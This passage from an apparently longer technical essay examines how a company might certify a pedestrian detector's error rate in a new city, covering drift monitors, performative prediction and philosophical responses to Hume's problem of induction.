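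An equivalence test needs a margin above zero, because no finite sample can rule out every tiny difference. It also needs a quantity that the company can measure. Comparing whole distributions of images takes far too many samples, so a company can realistically show equivalence only for a few features or for an error rate, and measuring an error rate requires labels.

The result also applies only to the period when the sample was collected. Timans and colleagues note that the reversed test supports claims about the future only if the distribution stays the same. They suggest that limits on how fast it can change might support weaker claims. For instance, if the error rate is at most 2 per cent today and the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most 0.001 per day, the error rate in 30 days is at most 5 per cent. This would give the certificate a justified expiry date. But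 the limit on the rate of change is another assumption about the street, and the opening of a tram line could violate it in one morning. Records of slow change support the limit only if the future resembles the past in that respect.

### When the monitor's own assumption fails

The bound on false alarms holds only if the images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose half of the training images show day and half show night. The cars start work in an identical city at dusk, so every image for the next several hours shows night. Exchangeability fails, and the monitor may raise an alarm even though the long-run mix is the same as in training. Consecutive video frames can also trigger a false alarm, because one unusual coat at a bus stop may appear in hundreds of frames, each counted as separate evidence.

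In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this can be in systems that forecast quantities such as electricity use 96 steps ahead and keep correcting themselves as the outcomes arrive. A betting monitor tracks the same errors that drive the corrections. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so a single surprising value affects 96 scores in a row.

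In a simulation where nothing changed, the monitor should have raised an alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It did so in 2 or 3 runs when each forecast had fresh outcomes, but in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restores the false-alarm guarantee if the monitor scores forecasts against the true model, but Han and colleagues have not proved this for a system that is still learning. On real data, this spacing reduced the number of runs with alarms from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11. Some of those alarms may have been responses to real changes.

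Learning also caused missed alarms. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, the system adjusted within 96 steps and its errors no longer clearly signalled the change. Within 960 steps, a related detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the original model's errors, and in none when it monitored the adjusted model's. A company that keeps retraining its detector should therefore run a frozen copy alongside it for monitoring.

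The response to an alarm also needs testing. In some runs, a brief disturbance in the weather data triggered a protective reset that made the forecasts diverge.

### When the model changes the street

Deploying a model can itself change the data, as when pedestrians learn that a car always brakes. Timans and colleagues cite an argument by van Amsterdam and colleagues that an effective model *should* affect the world, so some distribution shift may be a sign of success.

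In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced a theory of predictions that change what they predict. Suppose a program predicts how many people per hour will step into the road at a crossing, and cars slow down more when the prediction is higher. If the cars don't slow, ten people step out. Each additional person in the prediction slows the cars enough that, on average, another 0.5 people step out. The company trains the program on data from before the launch, so it predicts 10, and 15 people step out. After retraining it predicts 15, and 17.5 step out. Further retraining brings the prediction and the outcome closer to 20. A prediction of 20 produces 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 people, so training and deployment agree.

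If each additional person in the prediction encouraged 1.2 more people instead, the numbers would go from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep growing until something else stopped them. Every retrained model would be out of date as soon as the company deployed it.

In the general theory, D(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying a model with settings θ. A model is *performatively stable* if no other settings have a lower average loss on D(θ), the data that the model itself produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

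ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the distribution moves, in Wasserstein distance, per unit change in θ. The number γ is the least curvature of the loss as θ varies, and β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change. For squared error in the crossing example, γ/β is 1, so a response of 0.5 settles and one of 1.2 doesn't.

A neural network's loss doesn't usually curve upwards in every direction as its weights change, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the detector. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) replaces this condition with one on how the loss and the distribution respond to the model's predictions. The company would still have to observe people to show that they react weakly enough.

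A stable model can still be unsafe. At the stable point in the example, twice as many people step into the road as before the launch, and the program predicts this perfectly. Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish stable models from optimal ones, which have the lowest loss after people react to them.

People may also take months to change their habits. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) extends the theory to reactions that depend on earlier conditions as well as on the current model. The car company therefore cannot use images from human-driven camera cars to certify the model's accuracy around driverless ones, and even a sample from the first week after launch may be too early. The company would have to keep the model unchanged until pedestrians had adjusted, then sample again. If it later changed how the cars behave, pedestrians might start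 adjusting again.

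## The problem of induction and what any certificate presupposes

However often the company samples images from the new city, it will only have past images, but its certificate has to cover next month's. Philosophers call this inference from observed to unobserved cases *induction*, and in 1748 David Hume argued that no reasoning can justify it. If he was right, more labels and faster alarms would not remove the difficulty.

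### Hume's dilemma

Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked what argument leads from that experience to that expectation, and considered two kinds of argument.

A deductive argument that the course of nature will not change would have to show that a change is contradictory. But we can imagine, without contradiction, something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow, yet tastes of salt or burns like fire. Logic alone cannot rule that out, and past observations cover only snow that has already fallen.

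The other kind of argument appeals to experience. The future has usually resembled the past, so presumably it will again. This argument is circular because it relies on the past being a guide to the future, which is the assumption in question.

The company would be arguing in this way if it said that its last five certificates each held for a year, so the sixth will too. Some philosophers accept this kind of circular argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, they point out that the argument uses induction as a rule, not as a premise, and that nobody can justify deduction without using deduction either. But a bad rule can support itself in the same way. Someone who always expects patterns to reverse has nearly always been wrong, so by their own rule they should expect to be right from now on.

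Hume was "quite satisfied" in practice that bread would continue to nourish him, but he asked what that expectation rests on. A company can carry on without an answer, but an issuer is supposed to state what its certificate rests on.

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the principle that the future will resemble the past is too vague to use. Call an emerald "grue" if somebody observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, so one person can expect later emeralds to be green and another can expect them to be blue, each extending a pattern that has held so far. Mentioning a date doesn't disqualify "grue", because speakers whose basic words were "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational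 Complexity*, replies that such a vocabulary goes "against the grain of the world", but accepts that why the world has this grain is a real problem, which no analysis of language will solve. For the company, "the new city will stay like the training data" is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies in which respects.

### Two worlds that agree until January

Hume's first point applies directly to certificates. Suppose it is December, and the new city's history could go two ways. In world A, life continues as before, and the detector keeps missing somebody in 2 per cent of images. World B is identical until midnight on 31 December, when a fashion for mirrored umbrellas begins and the error rate rises to 30 per cent.

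Let D be everything the company has recorded by that midnight. A procedure C reads D and either issues or withholds the certificate "next year's error rate will be at most 5 per cent". Since D is the same in both worlds, C makes the same decision in both. If C issues the certificate, the certificate is true in world A and false in world B. If C withholds it, C rejects a detector that would have worked in world A.

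Sampling images at random doesn't change this. The procedure then issues the certificate with some probability p, which is the same in both worlds. If the company wants at most a 5 per cent risk of a false certificate in world B, p can be at most 5 per cent, so in world A the procedure will fail to certify a good detector at least 95 per cent of the time.

Klivans and colleagues used a similar argument about two cities with the same images and opposite answers. In their case a single labelled image would have revealed the difference, but here no image taken before January can. By February the company will know which world it was in, but it will then need a certificate for March, and the same argument will apply.

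The argument needs surprisingly little. It makes no assumption about the network, the number of images or the available computing power. It does need three premises:

- The procedure relies only on records up to the date.
- The certificate makes an unconditional claim about what happens afterwards.
- Both worlds are possible.

Rejecting the first premise means adding an assumption that excludes world B, and the certificate can then be trusted only as far as that assumption can. Rejecting the second means issuing a conditional certificate, such as "if next year's images come from the same distribution as this year's, the error rate will be at most 5 per cent". That statement can be true in both worlds, because its condition is false in world B. The third premise is hard to reject, since a new fashion would be enough to bring about world B.

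The argument shows only that the records alone do not exclude world B. It doesn't show that believing in world A is unreasonable. It also assigns no probabilities to the worlds, so it doesn't show that they are equally likely, or that world B is likely at all. Anyone who concludes that the certificate has an even chance of being false has added a bad premise.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* for machine learning seem to support a much more sceptical conclusion. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, and Wolpert took them to show that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

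Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the idea with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. For any prediction method, each pattern of successes, such as right, wrong, right, occurs in exactly one history. This is because the method's first guess is fixed, so knowing whether it was right determines what happened on the first morning, which determines the second guess, and so on. Every method is therefore right all three times in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in another three, and is wrong all three times in the remaining one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, including one that always expects the opposite of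 what has happened so far.

The mathematics is correct, but the assumption of equal probability is not neutral. It implies that after a thousand tasty breakfasts, the next one still has an even chance of being tasty. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that this amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned from experience, so unsurprisingly all methods do equally badly. Wolpert held that users of an algorithm must show that the real world is more favourable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must first justify the uniform distribution, and has not done so.

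A weaker result holds without that assumption. Any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another such method does well. In world B, for instance, a detector trained by people who expected mirrored umbrellas would succeed where the company's fails. Each method is therefore biased towards some kinds of world, and its user needs a reason to think that the actual world is one of those kinds.

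Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms make this bias an explicit input. Such an algorithm takes the data together with a *model*, which may be a set of candidate rules, and it is good if it does nearly as well as the model allows. The simplest example picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on n training examples. If there are N candidates, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

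√(ln N / 2n).

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picks the rule with the *most* mistakes ends up equally close to the worst candidate. Picking the rule with the fewest mistakes is clearly better justified, whatever the set of candidates. But the justification is relative to the model, because the best candidate will still miss mirrored umbrellas if all the candidates do.

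### Where a learning theorem assumes the future

That bound also requires the examples and the future cases to be independent draws from one distribution. To see how much work this assumption does, consider a theorem that Leslie Valiant published in 1984 and Aaronson discusses as a partial answer to Hume. Suppose that one of N candidate rules is always correct, and that a learner finds a candidate that fits all of its m examples. If

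m ≥ (1/ε) ln(N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, any such candidate errs on at most a share ε of cases. For a million candidates, an error rate of 2 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, 841 examples are enough.

The proof bounds the chance that a bad rule fits every example. A rule that errs on more than 2 per cent of cases has a probability below 0.98 of fitting one random example, and below 0.98⁸⁴¹, or about 4 in 100 million, of fitting 841 of them. Even if nearly all the million candidates are that bad, the chance that any of them fits every example is about 4 per cent.

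This looks like a deduction from a few hundred past cases to nearly all future ones, which Hume said was impossible. Written out for the company, though, the argument has two premises:

1. The rule errs on at most 2 per cent of cases from the distribution that supplied the examples.
2. Next year's images will come from that distribution.
3. Therefore the rule will err on at most 2 per cent of next year's images, apart from chance variation.

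Valiant's theorem supports line 1 with 95 per cent confidence. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 together. The theorem assumes line 2, which already includes the resemblance between past and future that Hume asked about. Line 2 is false in world B, but the theorem remains true.

Other certificates replace line 2 with a weaker premise. A distributionally robust certificate assumes a limit on how far the distribution moves, and a proof from a world model assumes that events stay within the possibilities the model describes. These premises can allow for many changes, perhaps even mirrored umbrellas if someone anticipates them. But each must exclude some version of world B, because a premise that allowed every possible future would support no claim about the error rate.

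### Justifying one assumption at a time

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that every induction needs some assumption about the world, but that different inductions need different assumptions. Inferring that all inductions share one assumption because each needs one is like inferring that one woman is everybody's mother because everybody has a mother. Hume may therefore have been wrong to ask for a single principle that justifies every induction.

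Norton (2003) builds on a similar idea in *A Material Theory of Induction* by comparing two inferences of the same form. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271 degrees, so all samples do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91 degrees, so all samples do. The first is so secure that chemists need only a few samples, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. The second is weak because "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Norton concludes that inductions are justified by particular facts, each within its own domain, and not by a universal rule.

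The company's tests on a few cameras may be good evidence about the whole batch, because the same factory made them all to the same specification. A few weeks of watching pedestrians is much weaker evidence about how pedestrians will behave next year, because no comparable fact keeps their habits the same. Norton's account therefore replaces the hopeless question "will the future resemble the past?" with several questions that engineers can investigate.

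However, the licensing fact also needs justification, which takes another induction with its own licensing fact. Sober thought that this regress still leads to scepticism, but Samir Okasha suggested that an infinite regress may be less bad than a circle. Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, denies that the regress has to end in a few bare observations. The uniformity of elements rests on atomic physics and chemistry, which rest on many other results, and in a mature science these support each other like the stones of an arch.

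This is a good description of why chemists trust melting points, but it doesn't defeat the two-worlds argument, because all the evidence for the arch also dates from before January. Some inductions also have much more support than others. Much of physics would need revising if bismuth stopped melting at 271 degrees, but hardly any other belief would have to change if pedestrians started carrying mirrored umbrellas.

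### Starting with probabilities

Followers of Thomas Bayes answer Hume with probabilities instead of certainties. In the eighteenth century Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls. If every proportion is equally likely at the start, and k of N draws have been white, the next is white with probability

(k + 1)/(N + 2).

After 100 white balls in a row, the chance that the next is white is about 99 per cent. By the same rule, if the detector has been right on 3,000 images in a row, its chance of being right on the next is 3,001 in 3,002.

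The calculation is reliable only to the extent that a city resembles an urn. Bruno de Finetti replaced the urn with a more general condition, the same exchangeability that conformal test martingales assume. He proved that anyone who regards an endless sequence as exchangeable must reason as if its members were independent draws from one unknown source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that exchangeability is a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. Anyone who assumes it must treat an image from next January just like one from last January, and so cannot allow for a change that begins on a particular date.

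A more cautious Bayesian could leave room for one by giving world B a probability of, say, 1 per cent and world A the rest. The rule for updating on the records D is

new odds of A to B = old odds × P(D given A)/P(D given B).

The two worlds match until January, so they give D the same probability, and the fraction is 1. After a million images the odds are still 99 to 1. Even if the detector never erred in world A, its expected error rate next year would be 1 per cent of 30 per cent, or 0.3 per cent. To meet a target of one error per billion images, the company would need to assign world B a probability below about three in a billion, and no amount of testing before January can lower it that far.

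Older records could help the company choose the starting odds. If no such change occurred in the past 20 years, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent, that one will occur next year. The company would need about 300 million years of records without such a change to reach three in a billion. The rule also assumes that years are exchangeable, so the same question arises on a larger scale.

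The philosopher Colin Howson drew from this the modest conclusion that Bayesian reasoning is a kind of logic. It shows which predictions follow from someone's assumptions and observations, but it doesn't supply the assumptions. A regulator can still use it to see how much of the company's confidence came from its tests and how much came from its starting assumptions. Zhao and colleagues similarly calculated how many extra miles a given doubt about City B would require.

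### Doing as well as anyone can

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but held that we can be justified in using induction without knowing that it will succeed. He compared this to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could. Suppose we keep estimating an error rate by the share of errors so far. If that share settles towards a limit, our estimates will eventually come as close to it as we like, and if it never settles, there is no limit for any method to find.

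An "eventual" guarantee is a serious weakness in a certificate because it has no deadline and infinitely many other rules offer the same guarantee. One could add 50 percentage points to the first estimate, 25 to the second, 12.5 to the third and so on, and the estimates would still approach the same limit. Reichenbach also compared induction to casting a net in unknown waters, where one may as well try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marc Lange's objection that this assumes trying has no downside. Here, the losses are large if the detector fails, and the company can choose not to launch.

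Gerhard Schurz has a more practical version, *meta-induction*, which combines the predictions of all available methods and gives more weight to those with better records. He uses a theorem from machine learning to show that, in the long run, meta-induction predicts as well as the best of any finite set of methods, whatever the data. The theorem doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, so it also applies in world B. Schurz adds that ordinary induction has the best record so far, so it is reasonable to prefer it.

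Sterkenburg has objected that the theorem supports meta-induction, which would drop ordinary induction if it started to fail. At most, the theorem supports relying on ordinary induction for the next prediction, and only if ordinary induction leads the other methods by so much that meta-induction's combined prediction is nearly the same as its own.

The best available method may also be bad. If every detector the company owns misses people under mirrored umbrellas, a method that does as well as the best of them will still miss those people. Like a statistical alarm, meta-induction responds to a change only after the predictions have begun to go wrong. Schurz's result is therefore a reason to keep comparing detectors and to switch when another does better, but it doesn't justify a promise in December about the error rate for the whole of the following year.

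### Whether proof escapes the problem

Hume's problem applies to proofs about the physical world as well as to statistical records, even though he didn't question deduction itself. In discussing applied mathematics, he argued that geometry helps an engineer work out what a law of motion implies for a particular machine, but the law itself comes from experience. For example, mathematics gives the stopping distance v²/2a from the speed v and the deceleration a, but it can't show that the brakes will still produce that deceleration next year.

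Logically, the problem of induction applies equally to proof and to probabilistic assurance, because for either kind of certificate one can describe a world that fits all the records but in which the certificate is false.

The two kinds of certificate make different assumptions about the world, however. A wet winter or a new tram line can undermine a failure rate estimated from road tests, but not a proof whose stated conditions already include rain and trams.

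The proof's assumptions can therefore be much weaker, but they aren't always. Assuming that the brakes can deliver at least 3 metres per second squared on every road we use rules out relatively few futures. A proof that the car never hits anybody may need dozens of assumptions about how people walk, dress and cross the road, and a single exception to any of them can invalidate it, whereas a long driving record needs no such list. So the problem of induction is a reason to prefer proof where a few physical limits are enough, and the driving record where the proof would depend on a long description of human behaviour.

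### Whether causes are better evidence than a long record

Engineers who know why a pattern holds usually trust it more. Hume anticipated this appeal to causes too. Even if bread nourishes because of some hidden power, people learned of that power only from its past effects, and it could change while the bread looked the same. Hume therefore thought that appealing to hidden powers only restated the problem of induction.

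David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster later argued, against Hume, that a long regularity needs an explanation, and that the best one is a law of nature, which will also hold in the future. But a law that held only until 31 December would explain the past regularity equally well. Foster answered that a law with an expiry date is more mysterious than one without. Most people would agree, but somebody who doubts induction can still ask why the less mysterious law should be the true one, so knowledge of causes doesn't refute Hume.

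Knowing the mechanism does give better grounds than a track record against more ordinary doubts. Suppose a car's tyres start with 8 millimetres of tread, lose 1 millimetre every 80 days, and must have at least 1.6. They have passed inspection on each of the past 500 days, so Laplace's rule gives them a 501 in 502 chance of passing tomorrow, and that estimate rises with every further pass. An engineer who knows the rate of wear can calculate that they will fail in 12 days. The record is misleading because it doesn't include what the engineer knows about wear.

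That knowledge also rests on past data, but the data are far more varied than one car's inspections. People have measured friction and wear on many materials, at many temperatures, in experiments designed to find exceptions. The company can use this evidence in a city where it has never driven. Aaronson considers the assumption of a single distribution the most serious drawback of Valiant's theorem, because it limits the theorem to learning like that of a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems. Scientists also look for explanations with what the physicist David Deutsch calls "reach", which predict what would happen in situations unlike any observed so far. Aaronson regards a mathematical theory of that kind of learning as an open problem, so nobody can yet calculate a figure for it like Valiant's 841 examples.

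A company that knows the causes also knows what to check. If grip depends on water, temperature and tread, the company can measure all three and has reason to expect trouble when one changes. It would not have that reason from a record of successful stops alone.

The advantage extends only as far as the causal knowledge does. The company can reasonably ignore a world in which every car's brakes lose half their force on 1 January, because it would conflict with a great deal of physics and engineering. World B conflicts with none of it, since mirrors still reflect light in the usual way and an engineer could explain afterwards why the detector failed. Only what people buy has to change, and the company has little except past fashions to help it predict that.
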